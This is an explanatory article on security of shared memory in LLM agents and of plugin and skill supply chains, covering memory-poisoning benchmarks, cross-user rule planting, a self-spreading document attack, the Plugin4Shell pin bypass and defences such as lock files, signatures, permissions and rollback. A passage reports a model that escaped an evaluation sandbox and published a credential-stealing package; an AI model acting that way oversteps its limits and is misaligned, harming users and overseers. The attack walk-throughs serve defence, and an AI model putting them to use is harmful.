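Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of an entry into six phases, from the first write to deletion. (Several of them work for MemTensor, which builds memory systems.) Suppose an agent reads an email claiming that the user wants a copy of every outgoing invoice sent to a certain address. The false claim could spread like this:

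1. The session ends and the memory system records what happened. If it stores the claim as the user's preference, nothing shows that a stranger wrote it.
2. The system summarises the record or merges it with similar ones. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, the stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. The term for this kind of change in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) is "memory laundering".
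3. In a later session, the system searches for entries that resemble the new request and adds the best matches to the prompt. A request about invoices brings back the false preference.
4. The agent follows it and forwards an invoice.
5. The system records that session as well. Memory now contains the original entry and an apparent precedent for it.

In a shared memory store, a false claim from one user's email can misdirect another user's invoice. But a summary may drop the claim, a search may miss it, or the model may not use it. Most experiments test only some of these steps, so their success rates are not comparable.

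### How far planted text travels

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that follows planted text through the whole memory cycle. It gives an agent a series of office, travel, banking or chat tasks, each in a fresh session, so the agent can carry over what it has read only through memory. The benchmark attaches hostile text to one tool result in the first session and does not interfere again. The main test used 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions, five open-source memory systems and the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

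They report four main measures:

- *Insertion* is the share of runs in which memory contained the poison, whole or in part, after the first session.
- *Retrieval* is the share of later tasks for which the system returned an entry containing poison.
- *Behavioural reach* is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session.
- *Task-level reach* is the share of all later tasks on which it did so.

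| Memory system | What it stores | Insertion | Retrieval | Behavioural reach | Task-level reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.92% | 89.84% | 45.70% | 21.02% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 97.85% | 86.18% | 38.71% | 20.38% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98.39% | 33.43% | 24.73% | 7.76% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core memory | 98.92% | 64.88% | 16.67% | 15.30% |
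| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.75% | 56.70% | 14.52% | 7.90% |

With A-MEM, the attack affected 45.70% of runs and 21.02% of later tasks. Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time, so they differed mostly in what happened after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word, but its searches returned only extracted relations, which did not include the text. In four systems the agent acted on only about a quarter of the retrievals, and in Mem0 on about 14%.

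The last two measures need to be read together for Letta, where the attack affected a small share of runs but almost as large a share of tasks. Assuming runs of equal length, the agent followed the planted text on about nine in ten later tasks in the affected runs, compared with fewer than half for A-MEM. This is probably because Letta keeps a core memory available in every session. In longer series that mixed several kinds of work, the attack's effect faded in the other four systems but stayed at around 15% of tasks in Letta more than 30 sessions later.

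#### Evidence that poison spreads to new entries

To find out whether the poison had spread, the team compared each memory before and after the first session and marked the entries where the poison first appeared. They then checked whether later searches returned those entries or ones the system had written or rewritten since. In A-MEM, 39.7% of the retrievals that contained poison included at least one entry written or rewritten after the first session. The share was 37.6% in Memora and between 18% and 23% in the other three systems.

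Only 1% to 8% of these retrievals included later entries without an original. The poison had therefore usually spread to later entries while the originals were still being retrieved, and deleting only the originals would leave some of it behind.

The team also had a language model revise the planted text for each memory system, using feedback from trial runs. Behavioural reach rose to between 30% and 71%, and the share of retrievals that included a later entry rose by 15 to 31 percentage points. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like established practice. That is plausible, but the revised wording alone could also have caused both increases.

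A fuller memory offered some protection. When the store already contained about 50 ordinary conversations, task-level reach was lower for every system than in the same kind of series without them, ranging from 0% for Letta to 5.3%. However, Memora's behavioural reach was still 45%, so the agent misbehaved on few tasks but did so in nearly half the runs.

MemoryDojo tests one agent with its own memory and no added defences. It provides good evidence that poisoned entries can multiply within a memory store, but it does not measure how they spread from one user to another.

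### Whether agents notice

In 104 of the 496 tasks in *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the test starts later in the cycle, when memory has already been contaminated with a rule that ties an innocent-sounding phrase to a harmful action. An ordinary request then happens to contain the phrase. Separate scores record whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack and whether it completed the legitimate task.

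Across twelve models, agents often failed to recognise attacks, particularly those that came through stored state, compromised skills or long chains of actions. Attacks through stored state or long chains also did the most damage. Even agents that avoided harm had often not recognised the attack. In a shared store, such an agent raises no alarm and leaves the entry for the next agent. Since the contamination is there from the start, the tasks do not measure how often hostile text gets into memory.

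The kind of falsehood also matters. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that all 20 models tested were susceptible to contaminated state, at rates from 20% to 100%. Models tended to correct false facts that conflicted with their own knowledge, and the paper contrasts these facts with planted preferences and personas. Much of what a firm would keep in shared memory, such as its naming rules or approval limits, is closer to a preference, because the model has no knowledge that could contradict it.

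### Several users of one agent

*MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that serves several people in a workspace and keeps everything they tell it in one shared conversation history. The attacker is an ordinary member of the workspace who presents a harmful rule as a helpful policy. The attack succeeds if the agent later applies the rule while serving someone else.

Defences against hostile text usually separate the user's instructions from the documents an agent reads. That does not help here, because the hostile text comes from a user. The four models tested resisted standard attacks hidden in documents at least 96% of the time. With one attack from a fellow user and one task, the results were much worse:

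| Model | Attack success | With an input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

The weakest model was the safest, perhaps because it was worse at following any standing rule. When five tasks ran at once, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. Patlan and colleagues also successfully attacked two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, from their own accounts. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The underlying problem is harder to fix because a team's agent has to accept instructions from more than one person.

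### Harm without an attacker

Well-meaning users can cause similar problems. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the stored explanation and gives the wrong number.

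The team wrote 34 such conventions by hand, each reasonable for the person who introduced it but wrong for somebody else. The team paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could complete correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the convention changed the second user's result.

The experiments covered two kinds of shared state. One was a conversation history in a simulated Slack workspace, taken from MURMUR. The other was a memory bank of past questions and the code that answered them, which the agent reused for new questions about intensive-care records in the eICU and MIMIC-III databases.

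They also tested a filter, a language model that rewrites each record before storing it, with instructions to keep the facts and useful steps but remove personal preferences and local rules. If it cannot separate the two, it stores nothing. The table shows contamination rates with and without the filter.

| Type of convention | Slack | eICU | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 83% → 0% | 89% → 63% | 59% → 28% |
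| How to process data, such as rounding | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 69% → 47% |
| Which procedure to follow | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 44% → 41% |
| All | 57% → 6% | 71% → 33% | 60% → 41% |

The filter worked well on conversation but much less well on the memory bank, where it removed the sentence stating a convention but left the code that implemented it. The agent then copied that code. A better filter might catch a rounding rule, since it sits in one line, but a procedure shapes the whole program and can't be removed by deleting a single line.

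Many of the errors were also hard to notice. Without the filter, 98% of the failures in eICU gave a wrong answer and 2% gave no answer. In MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, 41% of failures gave no answer, so those users at least knew that something had gone wrong.

The researchers designed the conventions to conflict with later tasks, so these rates estimate what happens once such a conflict exists. They do not mean that six in ten of all requests to a shared agent go wrong, because how often conflicts arise in a real office is unknown. The results also call for caution because the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

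### Bias in stored task records

An entry can also mislead without containing a false statement. Agents often store as examples the past answers that an evaluator judged best. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether an evaluator's preference for long answers could pass through these examples to a later agent.

A first agent produced four answers to each question, and an evaluator chose the one to store. One store came from a fair evaluator and the other from one that gave extra points for length. A second agent then answered new questions with each store in turn. Liu measured the difference as

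Γ = D(scores with biased memory, scores with clean memory)

where D is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. Zero means that the biased records made no difference.

With DeepSeek V4-Chat, Γ was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). When a language model summarised and merged the records first, Γ fell by about 84%, to 2.03, because summaries shorten long answers. In a separate test, rewriting the records to remove padding cut the effect by about 90%.

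But summarising does not filter out every kind of bias. Liu also tested an evaluator that favoured phrases such as "studies show". Summarising increased the frequency of these phrases from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words, but the increase had no measurable effect on the later agent in 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract gives a Γ of 11.45 for this bias, but that figure comes from a single exploratory run, and later runs did not reproduce it.

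For length bias, Γ was exactly zero with DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu concludes that newer models are immune, but the experiments used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the four candidates may have been almost identical. Both evaluators would then have stored the same answers, and Γ would be zero however susceptible the second agent was. Even with DeepSeek V4-Chat, the stored answers averaged 298 words in one store and 290 in the other. Three tests with fully biased records gave Γ values of 6.82, 9.7 and 13.18. The experiment shows that this kind of transfer can happen, but gives little idea of its size or of which models are safe.

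### Private memories linked by documents

In a shared store, one successful malicious write can expose every agent that reads the store to hostile text. Private memories remove that route, but documents can still carry hostile text from one agent's memory to another's. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who each have an assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot contact one another, but they read and write the reports and notes that people exchange.

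For an attack to spread, an assistant must store hostile text from a document, reproduce it in a later document and pass it to another assistant that does the same. In the larger simulations, attacks reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight steps.

The main version of the attack required the assistants to send their documents to an outside service the attacker controlled, so strict limits on network access would block it. Without that service, assistants have to reproduce the hostile text from memory, and it degrades at each step as they paraphrase or shorten it. Each step adds a chance that the chain will break, which is not the case with a shared store. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, only about 17% of chains would survive eight steps.

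Separating memories is therefore a real protection, but it does not isolate assistants whose users share their work.

### Partitions, ownership filters and what they give up

Many memory stores retrieve entries by their similarity to a request. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. The obvious protection is to restrict which entries each user's agent can read.

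Lin and colleagues describe an experiment called MemLeak, which used simulated users to test three ways to stop one user's entries from reaching another. The first divides the store into partitions, one for each user. The second keeps a single store but filters searches by owner, and the third checks the owner of each entry after the search. Each could work, but all three depend on knowing who owns an entry. A summary of five people's notes has no single owner, so the system would have to check all the notes that went into it.

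These protections also remove the benefit of sharing if they limit each user to their own entries. GitHub Copilot's records about a repository, for example, are useful because a colleague's agent can read them. An ownership filter suits travel preferences and passwords, but a wider group needs access to facts about a common project. A poisoned entry could still spread within that group.

Patlan and colleagues measured this trade-off. They used a small model to group users by task, and the agent could read only the history of the current user's group. No attacks from outside the group succeeded, though a colleague working on the same task could still plant a rule. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed in Slack fell from 81.3% to 66.7%, partly because the grouping sometimes cut people off from information they needed. The share fell slightly in the airline tasks, from 46.7% to 44.1%, and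 rose in the office tasks, from 72.0% to 75.1%.

The filter in *No Attacker Needed* has a different drawback. It lets everyone read the store but removes local rules, including those the whole team wants to keep. Yang, Li and colleagues measured how much the filter reduced errors, but their main results do not include how much useful guidance it removed.

Labels would restrict sharing the least, since every entry stays available and the model decides which ones apply. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), each preference was labeled with its user's name, and the prompt stated that the current user's preferences took priority. Agents still made mistakes such as applying another customer's preference for business-class flights. An ownership filter doesn't rely on the model to follow labels, because it keeps other users' entries out of the prompt.

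When one store holds several people's access keys, the way memory records who owns each key also affects agents' misuse of other users' accounts, according to *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026).

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tested a weaker form of separation, dividing a single user's memory by subject so that health notes, for example, would be less likely to influence advice about work. This reduced unwanted use of memories by 8% on average without reducing their useful influence. The gain was small, probably because the model could still see all the memories.

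### How closely test stores resemble real ones

The five memory systems in MemoryDojo are real open-source software, but a product's memory may be quite different. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), notes that Claude Code and OpenClaw keep lasting context in files, while LangGraph separates the saved state of one conversation from stores shared across conversations. People can read and correct a file of notes much more easily than a bank of old program code like the one in the hospital experiments.

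Most test stores are also small and new. MemoryDojo's main test began with an empty memory, and adding just 50 past conversations changed the results a lot. A company's store might contain years of records, which could make a poisoned entry less likely to be retrieved or give it more chances to match a request.

Deployed systems may have checks that the test stores lack. GitHub's agents compare a stored fact with the code it cites, which would make them less likely to accept a poisoned entry. Anthropic's stores can be read-only for some agents, which would make a poisoned entry harder to add. However, Patlan and colleagues got past Continua's safeguards against one user's instructions affecting another user.

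The largest gap is in research on memory for multiple users. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues) points out that memory systems and their benchmarks assume one user, although real agents often work in groups. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more research on accumulating and retrieving that state than on controlling or repairing it.

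Real memory stores with many simultaneous users can also fail in ways these experiments do not test. For example, *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes one agent updating a customer's shipping address while another keeps using the old one. Both entries were correct when the agents wrote them, so neither a poison filter nor an ownership check would flag them.

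## Version pinning, signatures and permission checks

Memory stores change with every session, but skills, plugins and many tool servers arrive as files, which are easier to control. A user can pin a file to one version, check who signed it and limit what it may do when it runs. These safeguards come from ordinary software and work less well for agents, which also follow written instructions and call remote services outside the files.

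### From a version label to a lock file

The simplest pin is a label such as "version 1.2.3", which works only if the label always refers to the same files. The package registry npm guarantees this by not allowing different files to be uploaded under a version number already in use, but Git tags can be moved to different code. In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Actions add-on used by more than 23,000 repositories, and moved its existing tags to malicious code. Projects that requested the add-on by tag received the malicious code, while projects that had pinned an earlier commit by its hash did not.

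A content hash makes the label unnecessary. The user records the hash of the files they reviewed, and the installer hashes what it downloads and stops if the two hashes differ. Git gives each commit, or snapshot of a project, a 40-character hash of this kind. The Awesome Copilot plugin marketplace asks for a full commit hash or a release tag that cannot change, according to a copy of its submission checks on git.cynarski.dev.

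A package's hash does not cover its dependencies. Molecule AI gives the example of a plugin that depends on version "^0.32.0" of an Anthropic package. The caret lets npm install any later compatible version, including a malicious one published after the plugin passed its audit. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every direct and indirect dependency. The command `npm ci` then installs exactly what the file lists.

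npm leaves the author's ordinary lock file out of a published package, so someone who installs version 1.2.3 of a tool server gets exactly that version of the server, but whichever versions of its dependencies npm selects that day. Authors can prevent this by publishing a different kind of lock file, but few do.

In *ProbeID*, researchers tested 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, keeping the servers' versions fixed. Seven tools stopped giving the responses originally recorded, three of them after the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions. Newer indirect dependencies are the most likely cause for those three, because a reinstall can bring them in. The other four may have relied on outside data or services that changed. The new responses were not necessarily worse, and sixteen servers are too few to estimate how common such changes are.

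Even a complete lock file covers only what the installer downloads. Red Hat (2026) points out that it does not cover what a remote server returns. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how a skill can also get an agent to install packages that appear in no lock file. A proposal called Seal, on samy-blog.pages.dev, would give different agents a common lock file for plugins and stop them from loading altered files. It too can only confirm that the files have not changed since the user pinned them.

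### Testing behaviour instead of files

*ProbeID* also proposes checking a tool by its responses instead of relying on files. When an organisation approves a tool, software sends it many valid test inputs and stores the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps. Before a later use, the software secretly picks some of those inputs, sends them again and scores how much each new response differs from the stored one, from 0 to 1. It rejects the tool if the average difference is too large. If two candidate tools match the stored responses almost equally well, it selects neither.

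The number of test inputs needed depends mostly on how different an impostor is. Suppose there are N candidates, one of them genuine, and every impostor's average difference exceeds the genuine tool's by at least γ. The software then picks the right tool with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of test inputs m satisfies

m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2N / δ)

With a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, ten candidates require 48 inputs and 100 candidates require only 67. But if the gap shrinks to 0.1, ten candidates require 1,199. Handling one subtle impostor therefore takes far more inputs than handling many crude ones.

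In a trial with an agent, the check reduced the tasks affected by a swapped tool from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent completed as many tasks as before, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would not have noticed the harm or the improvement. In a test on altered tools, 64 inputs were enough to catch every change that the stored inputs could trigger. Two altered tools always passed because no stored input triggered their changes.

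This check would have missed the fake Postmark server, because its responses were normal. The check is also hard to use on a tool that sends messages or makes payments, unless the tool has a test mode.

### The pin that four agents did not check

A plugin bundles skills, tool servers or both into one installation. GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and others published a common plugin format in August 2026, described in GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). A plugin marketplace is mainly a catalogue that lists each plugin's repository and, often, the commit that agents should install.

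On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four coding agents requested the pinned commit but never checked what they received. The four were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. In three of them, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker gains control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing the maintainer's account.
2. They create a branch, which is a named line of development, and give it the 40-character hash from the pin as its name. They make it the default branch.
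3. The agent asks Git for that hash. Git finds a branch with the same name and selects the branch instead of the commit.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

The attack on Gemini CLI uses a branch called FETCH_HEAD, a name that Git reserves for whatever it downloaded last. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing safeguard as one line that compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) adds that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without any action by the user.

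AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages in late September:

| Agent | Response | What the company's pages show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | The change log lists a new check of plugin commits |
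| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching entry in the change log |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR in August that it would not fix it | Google has moved most users to another product |

Digital Matters also found no security advisory from any of the four and no CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to look up known flaws. Meanwhile, GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as unaffected by changes in branches.

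OpenAI's change log is good evidence that Codex had the flaw. For Claude Code, the public evidence is AIR's account, including the confirmation it says it received from Anthropic. AIR sells a vetted marketplace and says its customers were not affected. Its headline figure of "millions of agents" refers to agents that ran vulnerable software, not agents that were attacked.

The exposure was also narrower than the headline suggests. AIR acknowledges that some code hosts, in practice GitHub, reject branch names that look like commit hashes, so attacking three of the four agents required a plugin stored elsewhere. Awesome Copilot accepts only plugins in public GitHub repositories, which would have blocked that version of the attack by accident but would not have protected Gemini CLI users.

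AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the agent turns the pin into files. That seems right, since a marketplace can record the correct hash, but only the software on the user's machine can compare it with the files that arrived.

### Signatures and build records

A hash can show that a file is unchanged, but not who made it. A digital signature can show both. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The difficulty is knowing whose key it is. For years PyPI, the Python package store, accepted signatures made with publishers' own long-lived keys, but its standard installer never checked them. In 2023, the engineer William Woodruff examined three years of signatures and could not find about 30% of the keys on the main public key servers. PyPI stopped accepting such signatures that year.

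Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets publishers sign their work without having to look after a key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, or an automated build service proves which project it is working for. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts about ten minutes. The publisher signs with a temporary key and discards it. A public log records the signature, so account owners can spot any they did not make.

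A build attestation is a signed record of how a package was built, including the source commit and the build service. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such a record is to forge. The first level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to prevent the project's build steps from accessing the signing keys. npm began supporting these records in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, both through Sigstore.

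A package can have valid signatures and accurate build records and still be malicious. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, by tampering with stored files that its automated build reused. The project's genuine build service then produced two releases containing a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers. Every signature on those releases was valid, and PyPI's records correctly named the repository and build process that produced them.

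Days later, the attackers used an old access token that the project had never revoked to upload two more releases. These had no attestation, so users who required one would have avoided them. The records for the first two releases also helped investigators find where the attackers had got in.

The leftover token also shows that a safer way of publishing gives limited protection while the old way stays open. In September 2025, after a worm spread through npm using stolen credentials, GitHub, which owns npm, announced that it would phase out long-lived publishing tokens. The problem persists. Trent describes a break-in that the security firm Mandiant reported a year later, in which a worm poisoned a package under the victim company's own name. A customer who checked only that the package came from that company would have installed it.

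Accounts are also weak evidence of identity. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet during a security evaluation. The model registered a PyPI account despite the email and phone checks, and published a package that stole credentials. According to Trent, 15 real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.

Attestations work the same way for tool servers on npm or PyPI as for any other package. One for the fake Postmark server would have named an unknown developer's repository instead of ActiveCampaign's, which would have helped anyone who checked. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that MCP does not require proof of a server's identity or content, so users trust a web address or a location on their own disk. It recommends signing the server's list of tools.

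Build records are less useful for skills, because most skills are uncompiled text. The published file is the source, so the only question about its origin is who wrote it. Users can check this with a signature if they know which author to expect, but a signature doesn't show whether the author's advice is honest or still correct.

### Limiting what an artifact may do

Permission checks can reduce the damage even when nobody has recognised an artifact as harmful. For the skill that matches invoices against payments, its author could declare that it needs to read invoices and contact the payment company. The harness would grant only those two permissions, a practice known as least privilege. It would block any other action and log the attempt for someone to audit.

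Permission limits work well when an attack needs access that the legitimate task does not. A ban on installing programs would have stopped the ClawHavoc skills from delivering their malware. It would not have stopped the fake Postmark server, which stole emails using the permission it needed to send them. To catch that, a separate program would have had to compare the recipients the agent named with those on the sent message.

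Some products are moving towards narrower permissions. *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) describes an August update to Codex with execution limits for each session and permissions that apply to a single turn. Short-lived permissions reduce what a hijacked agent can do later, but they may lead to more approval requests. Shen and colleagues list "consent fatigue" among the threats to MCP systems, because people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

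#### Comparing the declaration with the code

Declared permissions are useful only if somebody checks them against what the artifact does. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the set of capabilities in a skill's documentation, D(s), with the set in its code, C(s). Each capability is a pair, such as ⟨invoices, read⟩. If the invoice skill's code also reads customer files but its documentation doesn't mention them, ⟨customer files, read⟩ is in C(s) but not in D(s), and a reviewer should ask why. A capability in D(s) but not in C(s) is a permission the skill requests but doesn't need.

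Mismatches of the first kind seem fairly common. Guo, Chen and colleagues cite MCPDiFF, which checked 10,240 tool servers and found undocumented high-risk operations in about 13% of them. They applied their own system to 2,500 skills from ClawHub and report that over 90% of the most popular ones failed.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because any one of several checkers can block a skill in the first stage of the audit, so false alarms add up. If five independent checkers each wrongly objected to 5% of harmless skills, they would block about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure does support the more modest conclusion that a high download count is no evidence of a clean audit.

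*SkillProbe* also looks for dangerous pairs, such as one skill that reads private files and another that posts to the web. The high-risk skills formed one large connected network. This may reflect the method more than the skills, because any skill that reads files can be linked with any skill that sends data. The risk in a particular pair is still real, and reviewing skills one at a time would miss it.

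A program's capabilities can be hard to find in its code. A ClawHub audit of one plugin, published by OpenClaw, lists 163 findings. One concerns comments in which the developer says the code reads files and settings indirectly to avoid false alarms from OpenClaw's scanner. The explanation may be honest, but the same technique hides those reads from anyone checking the plugin.

#### Instructions have no fixed capabilities

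Plain-language instructions are harder to check than code. The invoice skill might contain the sentence "If a payment does not match, resolve the difference with the customer." An agent that can only read files would note the mismatch in a report, but one that can also send email and issue refunds could refund the customer. C(s) depends on the agent's other tools, so no reviewer can work it out from the skill alone.

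Li found a similar divide in a survey of skill systems. Systems that store skills as program code can usually test them by running the code, while those that store general lessons in words mostly have only indirect checks, such as whether later tasks go better.

Limiting what the agent can do is more practical than limiting the text it reads. If refunds above a certain amount always need a person's approval, it does not matter which sentence led the agent to attempt one. These limits make the agent somewhat less convenient, and someone has to set them for every tool. Logs can then show whether the agent stayed within its task. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that companies can now send records of Copilot's activity to a central Microsoft service, but such records can help prevent harm only if someone reads them or software raises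 an alarm.

### When a pin keeps a flaw in place

Pinning a version blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. NVD's *CVE-2026-29783 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes a fault in versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI up to and including 0.0.422. An attacker who can influence the agent's commands, for example through a file in a repository, can make it run hidden commands. A company that carefully tested version 0.0.422 and pinned it keeps the fault for as long as the pin stays in place.

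Plugin4Shell shows how hard it can be to know when to update a pinned version. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 covered dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed. A company that read the notes before every update would have seen no reason to hurry. There is a reasonable argument for leaving the flaw out of the notes, since other agents still had the same flaw in June and a clear note could have alerted attackers. But leaving it out penalises the users who are most careful about updates.

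Automatic updates have the opposite weakness, because they deliver a malicious release as quickly as a fix. Trent recommends turning them off wherever the agent does not fully verify what it installs. A waiting period is a compromise, and a 14-day delay would have avoided the malicious Postmark release, but not the altered skills on Skills.sh.

Waiting helps only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime. In those two cases, security companies found the attacks, so most users could have waited without delaying their discovery. Urgent repairs need an exception, though, and attackers can use it by describing a malicious release as an urgent repair.

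A better but slower method is to treat each update as a proposal:

1. A program notices the new version and prepares a new lock file.
2. It runs the organisation's own test tasks on the old and new versions in an isolated environment.
3. It compares their permissions and definitions. If the new version asks for more access, a person decides.
4. The organisation moves the pin and keeps the old lock file.

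Step 3 is the one that products tend to skip, as Ameur and colleagues found for tools whose inputs had widened.

This routine suits a company with a dozen important artifacts and someone to maintain them. A person with 30 plugins on a laptop is unlikely to follow it, and automatic updates from a publisher they trust are probably safer for them than old versions they pinned and forgot.

### Open publishing or a curated list

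Someone has to decide which artifacts are fit to install. An open registry publishes almost everything and leaves the checks to users and their agents, while a curated registry admits only artifacts its reviewers have examined.

Open publishing makes sense because many checks work only at the moment of use. Reviewers cannot know which other tools an agent will have, what a remote server will return next month or which indirect dependencies an installer will select. Plugin4Shell defeated the pin after review, on the user's machine. An open registry also lets authors release repairs immediately and publish specialised skills that no reviewer would find time for. However, every user then needs good checks. The available scanners disagree, and a freelance designer, for example, has no security team to sort out the alarms.

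With a curated registry, one competent review can protect thousands of users. Unlike a signature, a review can also stop lookalikes of well-known projects, because the reviewer can ask the real project whether it published them. The main drawback is the labour required. Between April and July 2026, the official MCP Registry gained about 174 servers a day. If each took 15 to 30 minutes to review, as the skills did for Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers, the work would take between 43 and 87 hours a day, or five to eleven people working eight hours every day. That excludes updates, and a whole server probably takes longer to read than a skill. A large company could staff this work, but a volunteer project could not.

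Curation also delays repairs and favours authors whom reviewers already know. It can create more trust than a single review justifies, as it did for AIR's test skill.

Public plugin marketplaces can stay open while each company curates a much smaller list from them. In May, GitHub (2026) began previewing a feature that lets a company set which plugin marketplaces its employees' Copilot agents use and install chosen plugins automatically. In November, according to KBY Technologies, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators require skills, tool servers and other additions to come through plugins. A list of a few dozen artifacts is short enough to pin, test and review again after each change. However, a thousand companies may separately review the same plugin, and one that finds a fault has no standard way to warn the others.

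## Rollback and recall: undoing a bad entry or skill

Pins and permission checks work before an artifact does harm. Once agents have used a bad entry or skill, someone may have to return the shared store to an earlier state, remove what the agents have since derived from the bad item, and reverse the actions they took outside the store. Rollback ordinarily means only the first of these steps. Even after it succeeds completely, a customer may still be waiting for a delivery that an agent wrongly promised.

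In their survey, Ding and colleagues similarly distinguish between reverting stored facts, compensating for half-finished tasks and undoing outside effects such as payments. Only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed offer any of these, and undoing outside effects is the rarest. Some form of forgetting appears in 66 of the works.

### One false entry and its consequences

Take a mail-order shop whose agents share one memory store. At nine in the morning, an agent misreads a carrier's website and saves the entry "Northgate delivers on Saturdays", which is false. By five o'clock, the error has spread:

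- A summary of carriers lists Northgate under weekend delivery.
- A summary of services says that the shop can deliver on Saturdays. This summary also rests on a correct entry about another carrier, Fenwick, so it is still true.
- A new skill tells agents to book Northgate for urgent Friday orders.
- An email promises a customer that Northgate will bring a parcel on Saturday.

The agents have also saved 40 correct entries on other subjects that day. When an employee notices the error, the shop has three ways to repair the store.

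| Method | What happens to the store | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | The entry goes, but both summaries and the skill stay | The entry's identifier |
| Restore yesterday's snapshot | The entry, both summaries and the skill go, and so do the 40 correct entries | A full copy of memory and skills from before the error, and the time of the error |
| Trace lineage | The entry, the carrier summary and the skill go, while the services summary and the 40 correct entries stay | For each summary, skill and action, the entries behind it |

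None of these methods can unsend the email. Tracing lineage would at least let the shop find it, if the harness logged which entries the agent used. Restoring the snapshot could make things worse by deleting the agents' only record of having sent the email.

Restoring a snapshot also discards more entries the longer an error goes unnoticed. After three weeks, the shop would lose three weeks of entries. It could copy the good ones back by hand, but only after checking that none of them relied on the false entry, which requires lineage. Many systems don't even have snapshots. *ChronoMem* (2026), which adds snapshots and version histories to an agent framework, notes that memory systems often keep no accessible copy of an entry they have overwritten or merged.

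Whichever method the shop chooses, it should quarantine the entry before deleting it, so that agents cannot read it but investigators can. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends this order because deleting first can destroy the evidence of what the entry affected.

### How complete lineage has to be

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, treat memory as a graph in which a link from one item to another means that the second was made using the first. If F is the set of bad items, the affected set C(F) contains F and everything that can be reached from it along these links. Their system works in three steps:

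1. It withdraws everything in C(F), so that agents cannot use it during the repair.
2. It rebuilds what it can from sound sources, weighing the value of each item against the cost of repair.
3. It tests the rebuilt items and returns those that pass, as long as any repaired items they rely on have passed too.

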